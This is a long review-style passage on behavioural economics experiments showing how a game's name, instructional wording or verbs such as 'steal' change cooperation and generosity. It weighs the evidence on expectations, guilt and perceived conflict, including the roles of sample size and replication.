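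The paid study also offers evidence on whether people are too cynical about each other. Players guessed the average contribution of everyone in the study, and they had a reason to be accurate because the closest guess won $10. Their guesses were still about 10 units too low. This study compared people's guesses with real decisions, while the blood-donation studies compared what people said about themselves with what they said about others.

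### A mixed record

The Stanford experiment became the standard illustration of framing in games. *Another frame, another game?* (2016), a review of theories about framing, cites it as evidence that a name can double the rate of cooperation. Later experiments seldom found an effect that large.

Bernold and colleagues list eleven studies that compared one label with another or with neutral wording. The earliest is a 1993 version of the Stanford experiment by Samuels and Ross. The others not already described are by Rege and Telle; Brandts and Schwieren; Dufwenberg and colleagues; De Haan and Van Veldhuizen; Tsikas; Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*; and Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*. In the table below, a positive difference means more cooperation under the wording that comes first. Cooperation is measured as the percentage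 of players who cooperated in the two-player games, and as the percentage of their money that players contributed in the group games.

| Study | Players | Wording compared | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-player games** | | | | |
| Samuels and Ross, 1993 | Not reported | Community, Wall Street | More than double | Not reported |
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | 48 | Community, Wall Street | +34.6 | Yes |
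| Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012 | 448 | Community, Stock Market | +18.5 | Yes |
| Engel and Rand, 2014 | 204 | Team, neutral | −1 | No |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015 | 52 | Community, Banker | −8.9 | Not reported |
| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | 204 | Community, Stock Exchange | +10.7 | Not reported |
| **Group games** | | | | |
| Rege and Telle, 2004 | 40 | Community, neutral | +20.7 | Narrowly missed |
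| Brandts and Schwieren, 2009 | 93 | Community, Stock Exchange | −0.5 | Not reported |
| Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2011 | 117 | Community, neutral | Not reported | No |
| Eriksson and Strimling, 2014 | 168 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | +8.7 | Narrowly missed |
| Tsikas, 2018 | 95 | Tax Avoidance, neutral | −2 | No |

Two of Bernold and colleagues' entries need correcting against the original studies. They list 528 players for Eriksson and Strimling, but only 168 of those players saw a named game. They also list the difference for Engel and Rand as positive, without giving its size, but Engel and Rand's regression implies a small negative difference.

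Counting the significant results in this table would be misleading because the studies differ so much in size. Rege and Telle called the common pot the "community box" for some of their Norwegian players and the "box" for others. They found a larger difference than Ellingsen and colleagues did, but it was not significant because they had only 40 players, compared with 448. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen had 52 players, and chance could easily have produced the apparent reversal they found.

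Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. With 24 players under each name, as in the Stanford experiment, cooperation rates have to differ by about 28 points to pass the usual 5 per cent test. If the true effect were 15 points, every significant result from an experiment that size would overstate it. If researchers were also less likely to publish non-significant results, the published results as a whole would overstate the effect. The largest difference in the table comes from one of the smallest samples, which fits this explanation. However, unlike most of the other players, those at Stanford met the same partner for seven rounds, so the difference may have another cause.

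In two-player games that compare a community name with a financial one, the average difference in cooperation, weighted by the number of players, is about 15 points. This figure is rough because more than half the players come from Ellingsen and colleagues' data. Engel and Rand's results are similar in size if one compares their team wording with their market wording instead of the neutral description. Compared with the market wording, the team wording produced 16 points more cooperation when cooperating cost little and 9 points more when it cost more.

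Bernold and colleagues observe that labels generally have weaker effects in group games than in two-player games. One plausible reason is that a player in a group of four has to guess how three other people will interpret the name, rather than just one. But the studies in the table can't show whether the number of players matters, because they mostly used different comparisons for the two kinds of game. Five of the six two-player studies compared two suggestive names. Three of the five group studies compared a suggestive name with neutral wording, which is likely to produce a smaller difference in any game. Only two group studies compared two suggestive names. Brandts and Schwieren found a difference of −0.5, and Eriksson and Strimling found one of +8.7.

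Bernold and colleagues also write that no study with a neutral condition had found a significant effect. They overlook Engel and Rand's market wording, which lowered cooperation significantly at both prices. The studies that found no difference from neutral wording mostly tested friendly labels, which are least likely to change behaviour if players already assume they are meant to cooperate. Tsikas tested an unfriendly label, "tax avoidance", and contributions fell by only 2 points. To have much effect, an unfriendly label may have to suggest rivalry with the other players, as the market story did, whereas tax avoidance mainly deprives the state.

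A word's effect also depends on what it means to the people who read it. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that the German word for "community" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, where it has unpleasant historical associations. Averaging the two countries would hide both effects. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the reverse of the Stanford result. In a repeated contribution game where some players moved first and others followed, players contributed significantly more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community".

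## Experiments with individualist and collectivist terms

The studies of names changed a word or a short story, but Buchter and colleagues rewrote the instructions using terms from economics textbooks and made players use those terms throughout the game. They then asked another 200 players what they expected of each other, to find out how the words affected behaviour.

### What the players read and did

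Each player saw the individualist, collectivist or neutral version described earlier. In the individualist text, a strategy is rational if it guarantees a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and choosing any other strategy is then irrational. In the collectivist text, an outcome is socially optimal if it has the largest total payoff and nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. A strategy is optimal if it can lead to such an outcome and otherwise suboptimal.

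Players had to answer five practice questions correctly before they could start. Two of these asked for the best reply to each of the other player's moves, but "best" meant different things in different versions:

| | Individualist | Neutral | Collectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other player cooperates, what earns the most? | For you: defect | For both together: cooperate | For both together: cooperate |
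| If the other player defects, what earns the most? | For you: defect | For you: defect | For both together: cooperate |

Players of the individualist version practised defecting whether the other player cooperated or defected, and players of the collectivist version practised cooperating in both cases. Buchter and colleagues wanted the neutral questions to give equal weight to individual and joint gain, so neutral players practised matching the other player's move, as a conditional cooperator does. After each round, neutral players also answered a question about what another player's "opponent" had chosen, so they too saw this competitive word.

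Everyone played ten rounds with S at 0 points, P at 1 and R at 2. The computer drew T at random between 2 and 4 for each player and kept it fixed across rounds. For any T in that range, a player earns more by defecting, but this lowers the pair's total. With T at 2.5, for example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains half a point and lowers the pair's total by one and a half.

A point was worth ten US cents online and ten pence in the laboratory, on top of a fixed payment of $2 or £5.

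Players thought they were meeting a new participant each round, but they were playing against a computer that cooperated or defected at random. After each round they saw the result, along with a move and payoff that the computer had made up for another supposed participant. They then answered a question about that move. Over the whole game, a player of the individualist version called a move "rational" or "irrational" ten times, while neutral players only worked out what the other side had chosen.

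### The effect on choices

In late 2018, 344 people played online through Mechanical Turk and 466 played in a laboratory at the London School of Economics (LSE). Buchter and colleagues left four LSE players out of some analyses. Most of the LSE players were students, and 77 had economics, finance or accounting as their degree subject, each with at least two years of economics courses. The LSE players defected more than the online players, but the difference disappeared without these 77 "economists". Buchter and colleagues therefore combined the other 733 players to measure the effect of the wording.

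Players defected more often with the individualist wording than with the neutral one. A gap this large would almost never occur if the wording made no difference (p = 8.2 × 10⁻⁶). The collectivist wording reduced defection, but the evidence for this is much weaker (p = .03 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). A two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The collectivist effect was significant among the online players (p = .039) but not among the LSE players (p = .11).

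In Buchter's regression on the LSE players, the individualist wording added 1.15 defections over ten rounds, and being an economist added 1.12. Economists who read the neutral version therefore defected about as often as non-economists who read the individualist one.

An extra 1.15 defections in ten rounds means cooperation fell by 11.5 percentage points. Engel and Rand's market story lowered cooperation by about 15 points or more, although their players only read a few sentences and chose once. Learning and repeating a vocabulary does not seem to have had a larger effect than reading a short story, though the two games also differed in payoffs and number of rounds.

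The wording had a similar effect on economists and on others, but with only 77 economists spread over three versions, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference. Buchter and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so they can say that it caused the extra defections. Their regression can't show that studying economics also caused defections, because economists chose their own subject and may have been more willing to defect before they took any courses.

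Money mattered too. Players with a higher T defected more, most clearly in the first round. Among the economists, T had no detectable effect.

Defection rose in all three versions as the game went on, but the differences between them more or less persisted. The computer's moves had the same random pattern in every version, so the players' experience of their partners cannot explain the differences.

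The weak effect of the collectivist wording fits Engel and Rand's finding that friendly words have much the same effect as neutral ones, but the results of the second experiment do not.

### What players expected of each other

In March 2019, Buchter and colleagues recruited 200 more people online and added two questions before each choice. They asked each player which strategy the other participant would choose. They also told the player that the other participant was predicting the player's move, and asked what that prediction would be. They treat the answers as measures of empirical and normative expectations.

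The table shows the results for the first round, before players had any experience of their partners:

| | Collectivist (55 players) | Neutral (78 players) | Individualist (67 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "cooperate" to both questions | 73% | 55% | 40% |
| Answered "defect" to both questions | 24% | 36% | 43% |
| Gave two different answers | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Cooperated | 78% | 53% | 42% |

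Players' choices were closely related to their expectations. Across the three versions, 88 per cent of players who answered "cooperate" to both questions cooperated, compared with 11 per cent of those who answered "defect" to both. In one-sided tests, players were more likely to expect cooperation with the collectivist wording than with the neutral one (p = .02), and less likely with the individualist wording (p = .04).

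In the second experiment, the collectivist wording had a clear effect on defection over the ten rounds (p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁴), while the effect of the individualist wording was not significant (p = .102). In the first experiment, the reverse was true. Buchter suggests that the smaller sample may explain the difference, or that asking players about their expectations may have changed their behaviour. In both experiments, players defected most with the individualist wording and least with the collectivist wording, but it remains unclear which wording has the larger effect relative to neutral wording.

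The stakes may also have been lower. Buchter reports the same ten cents a point as before, but the average bonus was 84 cents, compared with about $1.70 in the first online study. Even players who always cooperated should have averaged about $1 against a computer that cooperated half the time, so players in the second experiment probably earned less per point than the stated rate.

### From expectations to norms

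Buchter and colleagues conclude that the words worked by making players follow a social norm of either cooperation or defection. They reach this conclusion mainly by elimination. If the words had just made players greedier or more generous, or had shown them how to get what they already wanted, players' expectations about what others would do should not have affected their choices, because purely selfish players always defect and players who want only the largest total payoff always cooperate. But these expectations had a very large effect.

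The first-round figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the wording's effect could have come from differences in players' expectations. If players with the same expectations had cooperated at the same rate in every version, cooperation would have been 68 per cent with the collectivist wording and 46 per cent with the individualist wording, a gap of 22 points. The actual gap was 36 points, so differences in expectations would explain about three fifths of it, provided that they caused the choices. The rest could be chance, because the groups are small. For example, among players who expected cooperation, 38 of 40 cooperated with the collectivist wording and 36 of 43 with the neutral wording, which is not a significant difference.

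A social norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires a normative expectation, which the second question probably did not measure. It asked what the other participant thinks you "will choose", which is a prediction rather than a view of what you ought to do.

The answers also cannot show which kind of expectation mattered, because only 20 of the 200 players answered the two questions differently in the first round. Ten expected the other player to cooperate but thought that the other predicted defection, and four of them cooperated. The other ten had the opposite combination, and three of them cooperated. An earlier experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao found that what people expect others to do predicts their behaviour better than what they expect others to think they should do. Buchter found no sign of this, but acknowledges that too few players gave different answers to test it.

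The elimination argument also leaves out preferences that depend on what the other player does. A player who dislikes unequal results might feel each point of difference between the two payoffs as a loss of half a point. With T at 3, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 to him, while defecting is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and defecting is worth 1. He does best by matching the other player, so his choice depends on what he expects that player to do, even though he needs no norm and does not care what anyone expects of him. Words that strengthened his dislike of inequality would change his preferences, but his choices would still depend on his expectations.

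Buchter also considers whether players used the wording as a signal to coordinate with each other. She replies that this is compatible with a norm, because Bicchieri's definition leaves open why people comply. They may fear punishment, want praise or simply wish to coordinate. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative, since it no longer identifies the players' motives.

Buchter and colleagues too quickly dismiss the idea that the wording affected how well players understood the game. In the practice questions, individualist players never had to work out a joint total, collectivist players never had to work out their own best reply, and neutral players worked out one case of each. The questions therefore did not ensure, as the paper claims, that everyone knew that defecting always earns the player more and cooperating always earns the pair more. In Engel and Rand's experiment,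 people who got practice questions wrong cooperated more than the rest. Some of the extra defection with the individualist wording may therefore have come from players who had just learned that defecting would earn them more.

However, better understanding cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 27 individualist players who expected cooperation in the first round, 23 cooperated, even though they had just worked out that they would earn more by defecting.

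To show that a norm affects behaviour, Bicchieri recommends measuring people's expectations and separately testing whether behaviour changes when those expectations are met. Buchter counts the first experiment as such a test, but it changed the wording, which may have affected more than expectations. A more direct test would keep the wording the same and truthfully tell some players that most earlier players had cooperated, and others that most earlier players thought one should cooperate. Buchter and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

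### Whether expectations follow from choices

Expectations and choices would also be correlated if players first decided what to do and then assumed that others would do the same, which psychologists call a consensus effect. Buchter argues that this effect cannot explain the results, because it would have disappeared once players saw their partners moving at random, but the differences in behaviour lasted all ten rounds.

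A consensus effect is an effect on expectations, and in the second experiment the differences in expectations shrank. By the end, a little under half the players in every version seemed to be moving towards expecting cooperation, yet collectivist players generally kept cooperating more than the others. This could have happened if the wording had changed what players wanted to do and their early expectations had merely reflected that. Buchter's explanation for the lasting difference is that people follow an active norm by default until they have seen enough evidence against it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

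Research on other games shows that what people do can influence what they say they expected. Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, had 145 people play a game in which two players each picked one of four boxes and won €7 each if they picked different ones. After choosing, players said how likely others were to have picked each box, and could win another €7 for an accurate answer. The average probability they gave to their own box depended on whom the question was about:

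| Question about | Average probability given to own box |
|---|---|
| All other participants | 23.0% |
| One participant who was not the player's partner | 20.5% |
| The player's partner | 15.9% |

Players had no reason to expect their partner to choose differently from anyone else, since the partner was a participant picked at random. But a player who said that his partner had probably picked the same box would be admitting to a poor choice. Bauer and Wolff infer that players adjusted their stated expectations of their partner to justify their own choice. To test this, they asked other players for their expectations before they chose, when there was nothing yet to justify. When asked about their partner, these players gave their own box a probability about four points higher than players asked afterwards did. When the question concerned somebody else, the two groups hardly differed.

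How researchers ask about players' expectations affects how often players appear to act on them. When Bauer and Wolff asked about the partner after the choice, 71.5 per cent of choices were the best reply to the player's stated expectation, compared with 50.2 per cent when they asked about all other participants.

The journal version, *Biases in belief reports* (Folli and Wolff, 2022), adds an experiment in which 222 people played a game with two roles. Each player chose left or right. Both earned more if they chose the same side, but one role earned more when both chose left and the other when both chose right. Players then swapped roles and got new partners. Before choosing again, they said how likely somebody in their previous role was to choose left. Those who had chosen left in that role gave a probability about 23 percentage points higher than those who had chosen right. The gap was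 similar whether the question was about the new partner or about everyone in that role.

Buchter and colleagues asked their questions before each choice, as Bauer and Wolff recommend, so players in the first round had no earlier move to justify or project onto others. They may still have decided on a move while reading the instructions and then given answers that fit it. In later rounds, players' earlier moves could have influenced their answers, since the experiment by Folli and Wolff suggests that people's past moves affect what they expect of others even when the question comes before the next choice.

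These influences are also hard to detect in the prisoner's dilemma, because both probably push a player's stated expectations towards his own choice. In the game with four boxes, a player who projects his choice onto others gives his own box a high probability, while a player who justifies his choice gives it a low one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector may expect defection because he thinks others are like him, or may say he expects it because defecting against a defector is easier to excuse. Either would help to produce the close match between expectations and choices that Buchter and colleagues found. Judging by their account of the payments, they also appear not to have rewarded accurate answers, and Bauer and Wolff found distorted answers even when players could win a prize for accuracy.

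The first-round difference in expectations between the versions is better evidence, because players received their wording at random. It shows that the wording changed what players said they expected, but not that these expectations led them to cooperate or defect.

### Several cues at once

The versions differed in several ways at once, and Buchter considers the objection that so many cues push players rather than nudge them. She answers that a norm depends on expectations about what others will do and about what one should do, so the experiment needed cues for both. It used "opponent" and "co-player" for the first, and "rational" and "optimal" for the second. She adds that textbooks contain both kinds of cue and that the experiment's cues were no stronger.

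This is a reasonable answer if the question is whether textbook language as a whole can change behaviour, but it does not show which words matter. Buchter cites earlier experiments in which a competitive or cooperative description was enough to change behaviour, so "opponent" alone might have had some effect. But she also notes that Belaus and colleagues failed to replicate one of these experiments, by Kay and Ross.

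Approving words can change choices even when the way players refer to each other stays the same. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes a study by Capraro and Rand in which people chose between an equal division of money and one with a larger total. They tended to choose whichever the instructions called the "nice thing to do". The same review mentions an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of honesty and humility were more willing to take a bribe when the instructions presented it as an act of cooperation. Even the players in Buchter and colleagues' neutral condition may therefore have been somewhat more inclined to choose the move called "cooperate".

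Disapproving words may also matter. Players of the individualist version had to classify cooperation as "irrational", which is close to an insult, while players of the collectivist version only had to classify defection as "suboptimal", a technical term. This could help explain the stronger individualist effect in the first experiment, though not why the second experiment found the reverse.

### Invented partners and guesses about the purpose

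Using random computer moves kept the effect of the wording separate from the effect of other people's choices. If real players had met each other, one defection could have led to others. But the design required deceiving the players, which experimental economists generally discourage. Buchter defends the deception on the grounds that the study needed it, it did no harm, players learned the truth afterwards, and an ethics committee had approved the design.

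A computer that cooperates half the time is also an unusual partner. In the example given earlier, a conditional cooperator switches from defecting to cooperating when he puts the chance of cooperation above one half, and players learned from the random moves that the chance was almost exactly that. They would have learned something else from real partners who had read the same instructions. In the first round of the second experiment, 78 per cent of collectivist players and 42 per cent of individualist players cooperated. Playing against others from their own version would have confirmed the collectivist players' hopes and the individualist players' suspicions, and the difference between the groups might then have grown. Buchter suggests running this experiment. So far, she and her colleagues have only simulated such encounters on a computer.

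Players may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The subtitle "A study on rationality", followed by a lesson on which move is rational, is a strong hint. At the end, Buchter and colleagues asked players whether they had guessed what the study was testing. At LSE, 14 per cent of individualist players gave answers suggesting that defecting was the right thing to do, compared with 8 per cent of neutral and 9 per cent of collectivist players. Many of them mentioned that the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

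Buchter and colleagues repeated their analysis after excluding players who had given an answer of this kind or guessed that the study was about language. The effects of both wordings on behaviour were almost unchanged among the remaining 660 of the 733 players. In the second experiment, players of the collectivist version remained more likely to expect cooperation in the first round, but players of the individualist version were not significantly more likely to expect defection (p = .15).

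This check removes only players who could say what they suspected and chose to do so, and people can take a hint without being able to put it into words. Buchter also argues that people who wanted to please the experimenters would not have let their choices depend on what they expected of other players. But a player who takes the instructions as a hint to cooperate has good reason to think that others reading them will too, so he would both cooperate and expect cooperation.

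The second experiment partly replicates the first, because the wording again changed how often players defected. No independent team seems to have repeated either experiment, and no journal appears to have published the paper since 2020.

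## Why wording changes choices: expectations and preferences

The wording in Buchter and colleagues' experiments may have affected choices by changing what players expected of each other or how much they minded letting somebody down. A short calculation shows how either change could produce the same choice.

Suppose that a player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points would feel guilt as bad as losing *g* points if he defected against a cooperator, and that he thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating gives him 2 points with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an expected value of 2*p*. Defecting gives him 3 − *g* with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an expected value of 1 + 2*p* − *gp*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when *gp* is at least 1, that is, when *p* is at least 1/*g*.

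| | Chance he gives to cooperation (*p*) | Guilt (*g*) | Chance he needs (1/*g*) | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.45 | 2 | 0.50 | Defect |
| A name that raises his expectation | 0.55 | 2 | 0.50 | Cooperate |
| Wording that raises his guilt | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.40 | Cooperate |

We cannot distinguish the last two rows by counting choices alone. Researchers have tried to separate them by giving the same wording to players who don't have to guess what the other player will do. If the wording still changes these players' choices, expectations cannot be the reason.

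### Players who have nothing to guess

Ellingsen and colleagues ran two experiments in which players did not have to guess how the other player would respond to the game's name. In one, the players moved in turn, so the second knew what the first had done. In the other, only one player controlled her action, so the other's move could not depend on how he understood the name. The gap between "Community" and "Stock Market", which was 18.5 points when both players chose at once, vanished in both experiments. If the name "Community Game" made people want to cooperate, it should have affected these players too.

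In the example above, a second player whose partner has cooperated knows that *p* is 1, so she cooperates if her guilt is worth at least 1 point. A name that raised her guilt from 0.8 to 1.2 would change her choice, but a name that only made people expect more cooperation from their partners would not. The result therefore counts against the idea that names change guilt, or any similar wish to cooperate.

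The first player still has to guess how the second will respond. If she defects, the second player will defect too, and she gets 1 point. If she cooperates, she gets 2 points from a partner who reciprocates and nothing from one who doesn't, so she should cooperate if she thinks at least half of all players would reciprocate. If the name made strangers seem kinder, it should therefore still affect her choice. Because the effect vanished, Ellingsen and colleagues favour a narrower explanation, that the name helps players coordinate. Two players who would both feel enough guilt can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and when they choose at the same time, they can use the name to guess which to expect. When they move in turn, they don't need the name, because the first player's move determines which outcome they reach.

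*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* is hard to reconcile with this. Its players also moved in turn, yet they contributed more under "Wall Street" than under "Community". Because they played repeatedly, they had more to guess about than players who meet once, but if the coordination account is right, moving in turn should still have made the name less useful to them. The difference in contributions disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. The paper concludes that names change beliefs rather than preferences. That inference is weaker than it looks, because if the names had changed what players wanted to do, a consensus effect could have changed their expectations too.

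Dictators have even less to predict, since the recipient has no move. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, cite three large earlier experiments in which a dictator game's name had no significant effect on generosity. One also varied the label on the dictator's action, and the other two varied what the recipient knew about the game, but neither change mattered. To check that names affect similar participants in some games, the experimenters recruited 400 other people through Mechanical Turk for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When it was called the "Community Game", 65 per cent cooperated, compared with 58 per cent when it was called the "Profit Game".

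That check only just succeeded. With about 200 people under each name, a gap of 7 points would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. The gap was statistically significant (p = .043) only after adjustment for players' gender, age and country. So one game showed a small effect and the other showed no detectable effect, but a dictator experiment needs a very large sample to rule out an effect as small as 7 points.

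Goerg and colleagues made the comparison more directly. They recruited students at the University of Cologne and matched the two games as closely as they could:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start, in "Talers" | 100 for each player | 200 for one person, nothing for the other |
| "Give" version | Each player can transfer money to the other | The dictator holds the money and can transfer some to the recipient |
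| "Take" version | Each player can transfer the other's money to himself | The recipient holds the money and the dictator can transfer some to himself |
| What doubles in value | Whatever a player gives or leaves to the other | Whatever the dictator gives or leaves to the recipient |
| People who made a choice | 106 | 96 |

Each person played one version of one game, once. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take" and changed only the direction of the transfer. Because of the doubling, generosity increased the total in both games, unlike in an ordinary dictator game. If everyone in either game gave or left a third of the money, each person would end with about 133 Talers.

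Players in the prisoner's dilemma were more than twice as cooperative in the give version as in the take version, but dictators were about equally generous in both. In a regression that allows for the many choices at the ends of the scale, the estimated effect of the take version was −36 in the prisoner's dilemma and −4 in the dictator game, each with a margin of error of 18 or 19. These estimates are more than two standard errors apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the games.

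Players' expectations showed the same pattern. Players guessed what their partner would transfer and what their partner expected of them, and earned 10 Talers for each correct guess. Both guesses were much more hopeful in the give version of the prisoner's dilemma, while neither dictators' nor recipients' guesses differed significantly between versions of the dictator game. Goerg and colleagues point out that players guessed after choosing, so they may have projected their own behaviour onto others.

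These versions changed more than a name, but they show that changing the wording can affect behaviour much more when two people have to anticipate each other's choices.

### What others expect of you

A dictator may care what the recipient expects, even though he doesn't need to predict the recipient's move. Dufwenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary game in which a dictator divides $1,000. He may think the recipient expects half if the experimenter calls it "the let's-split-a-grand game", but only some small change if the experimenter calls it "the German tipping game". A dictator who feels guilty about giving less than the recipient expects will give far more under the first name, even though the name doesn't change how much he dislikes feeling guilty.

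In economics, a first-order belief is about what someone will do, and a second-order belief is about what someone else believes. In this example the name changes only a second-order belief. A name can therefore affect dictators without changing their preferences. If it has no effect on them, as in the experiments above, it has probably changed neither their preferences nor any second-order beliefs that matter to them.

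Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the idea with 255 people, almost all of them students in Bonn, in a public goods game for groups of three. Each player had 20 Talers, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5, so a player got back half a Taler for every Taler he put in. They write the payoff of a guilt-averse player as

*u* = 20 − *a* + ½ × (total contributions) − *γ* × max(0, *c* − *a*)

Here *a* is his own contribution, *c* is the contribution he thinks the others expect from him on average, and *γ* (gamma) is his sensitivity to guilt. The last term is zero if he contributes at least *c*. Below that level, each further Taler he contributes costs him half a Taler and reduces his guilt by the equivalent of *γ* Talers. He therefore contributes nothing if *γ* is below one half, and exactly *c* if it is above one half. Suppose *γ* is 0.6 and he thinks the others expect 8 Talers. He would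 gain 4 Talers by keeping them but feel 4.8 Talers' worth of guilt, so he contributes all 8. If a different name led him to think they expected only 5, he would contribute 5.

They also consider reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness. In their model, reciprocity depends on how much a player expects the others to contribute, while guilt depends on how much they expect from him. A contribution counts as kind if it is above 10, the middle of the range. Each Taler a player contributes still costs him half a Taler, but it also gives him a satisfaction of *Y* × (*b* − 20), where *b* is the total he expects from the other two and *Y* is his sensitivity to reciprocity. If he expects 15 from each, the satisfaction is 10*Y* per Taler, and he contributes everything as long as *Y* is above 0.05. If he expects 9 from each, they seem unkind and he contributes nothing.

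Half the versions called the session "the experiment" and half called it "the community experiment". Dufwenberg and colleagues crossed this with a give and a take version. The averages, in Talers out of 20, were:

| | Give | Take | Neutral name | "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What players contributed | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| What they expected each of the others to contribute | 7.5 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
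| What they thought the others expected of them | 8.1 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The German word for "community" lowered all three figures, though most of these differences were only marginally significant. The take version clearly affected both kinds of belief and had a weaker effect on contributions.

In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006) report that a player contributed about 0.7 Talers more for each extra Taler he expected from each of the others, averaged over the four combinations of name and version. At that rate, the drop of 1.3 Talers in expectations under "community" would lower contributions by 0.9, about half the actual drop of 1.7. The drop of 2.7 in expectations in the take version would lower contributions by 1.9, more than the actual 1.4. If beliefs caused the contributions,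 they would explain all the effect of give and take but only part of the effect of the name.

Contributions also rose with second-order beliefs, as the guilt theory predicts, but the two kinds of belief rose and fell together, so the experiment cannot show whether guilt or reciprocity motivated the players. In each combination, between 28 and 32 per cent of players contributed nothing even though they thought the others expected them to contribute something. The theory allows for these players by assuming that they feel little guilt.

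The average of 0.7 also covers a wide range, from 0.97 in the give version called "community" to 0.37 in the take version with the same name. If wording only changed beliefs, players with the same beliefs should have contributed the same amounts in every version. Dufwenberg and colleagues conclude that frames also changed how strongly people responded to their beliefs. Players reported their beliefs after choosing, so some of the variation may come from how they justified their choices. Bernold and colleagues, who measured preferences separately, likewise found that framing could strengthen or weaken the link between beliefs and contributions.

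### A game that looks less like a contest

Perhaps the name changes how players see the game itself, rather than what they expect or how much they care about others. Columbus and colleagues propose that people readily judge how far their interests conflict with another person's, and that "stock exchange" makes the conflict look sharper than "community" does. They show in a formal model that this difference in perceived conflict can change cooperation while first-order beliefs and social preferences stay fixed.

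The opening example shows how this might work. A player with *p* at 0.45 and *g* at 2 defects because he has read the payoff for defecting against a cooperator as 3. Suppose he instead gets a vaguer impression that there is less to gain from defecting, and acts as though the payoff were 2.7. Defecting is then worth 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.865, while cooperating is worth 0.9. He therefore cooperates, although he thinks his partner is no more likely to cooperate and he would feel no more guilt about defecting.

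Columbus and colleagues tested why a game's name affects cooperation in two studies with 1,615 people, asking players how they saw the situation and what they expected others to do. Perceived conflict of interests statistically accounted for the link between name and cooperation, but beliefs and preferences did not. This analysis has the same weakness as those based on beliefs, because players who want to defect may describe the game as more of a contest. However, the researchers also altered perceived conflict independently of the name, and this changed cooperation, though they treat that result as exploratory.

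In their studies, the game's name did not always affect behaviour. It had its usual effect when players chose between cooperating and defecting, but not in the second study, where they chose how much to cooperate. The range of options may matter, though players in Cologne could also choose any amount, and the give and take versions had a large effect on them.

### Verbs that condemn the selfish choice

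Unlike a name such as "Community", which describes the situation, a verb such as "steal" describes what the player is about to do. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) tested verbs on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk to play the dictator in an "extreme" dictator game. Either the dictator got 50 cents and the recipient nothing, or the reverse. Because nobody could split the money, the instructions could stay the same apart from one word. Some dictators chose between "Steal from the other participant" and "Don't steal from the other participant", while others chose between "Boost the other participant" and "Don't boost the other participant". Other groups read "take", "demand", "give" or "donate".

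Another 221 people made no choice about money. They read all six versions and rated each option from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right", which Capraro and Vanzo converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They then subtracted the rating of the selfish option from that of the generous one. The larger this moral gap, the worse the selfish option looks by comparison. In the table, the generosity figures for "steal" and "boost" are the reported ones. The other percentages, and the differences in the moral gap, follow from the published regressions:

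| Verb in the instructions | Chose the generous option | Moral gap compared with "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | – |
| Give | about 9% | +0.11 |
| Donate | about 12% | +0.16 |
| Demand | about 15% | +0.28 |
| Take | about 15% | +0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |

Six times as many people gave up the money when keeping it was described as stealing as when it was described as failing to boost somebody. People were significantly more generous with "steal" than with any other verb. Among the other five verbs, the only significant differences were between "boost" and "demand" and between "boost" and "take". The lack of a significant difference between "give" and "take" agrees with the Cologne result.

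The verbs for generous acts did not make people generous. Presumably hardly anyone thinks it is wrong not to boost a stranger, but most people think it is wrong to steal from one. The wording seems to have worked by making the selfish choice look bad rather than making the generous one look good.

The six verbs rank in the same order by ratings as by choices, which is good evidence that the two are connected, especially as the raters had no choice of their own to justify. Capraro and Vanzo also argue that the ratings must predict choices well because, for every pair of verbs, the difference in ratings predicts generosity at the same level of significance as the verb itself. This is bound to happen, because each verb has a single rating, so within a pair the rating only relabels the verb. The evidence for a connection is therefore the matching order, which is based on only six verbs.

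Capraro and Vanzo also removed 22 per cent of responses, at least partly because people had failed one of two comprehension questions, which contained the verbs being tested. If more people failed when the verb was "steal" than when it was "give", the remaining groups may have differed in more than the word they read. The experiment had only 50 cents at stake, so it can't show whether anyone would pay $50 to avoid the word "steal", and Capraro and Vanzo accept that the effect may shrink when the stakes are very high.

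Capraro and Vanzo reason that the word "steal" must affect choices through preferences, because beliefs play no role when the recipient has no move. The lack of a move rules out predictions about the recipient's behaviour, but not second-order beliefs like those in the tipping example. A dictator who reads "steal" may think that the recipient expects to keep the money, and may feel guilty about disappointing him.

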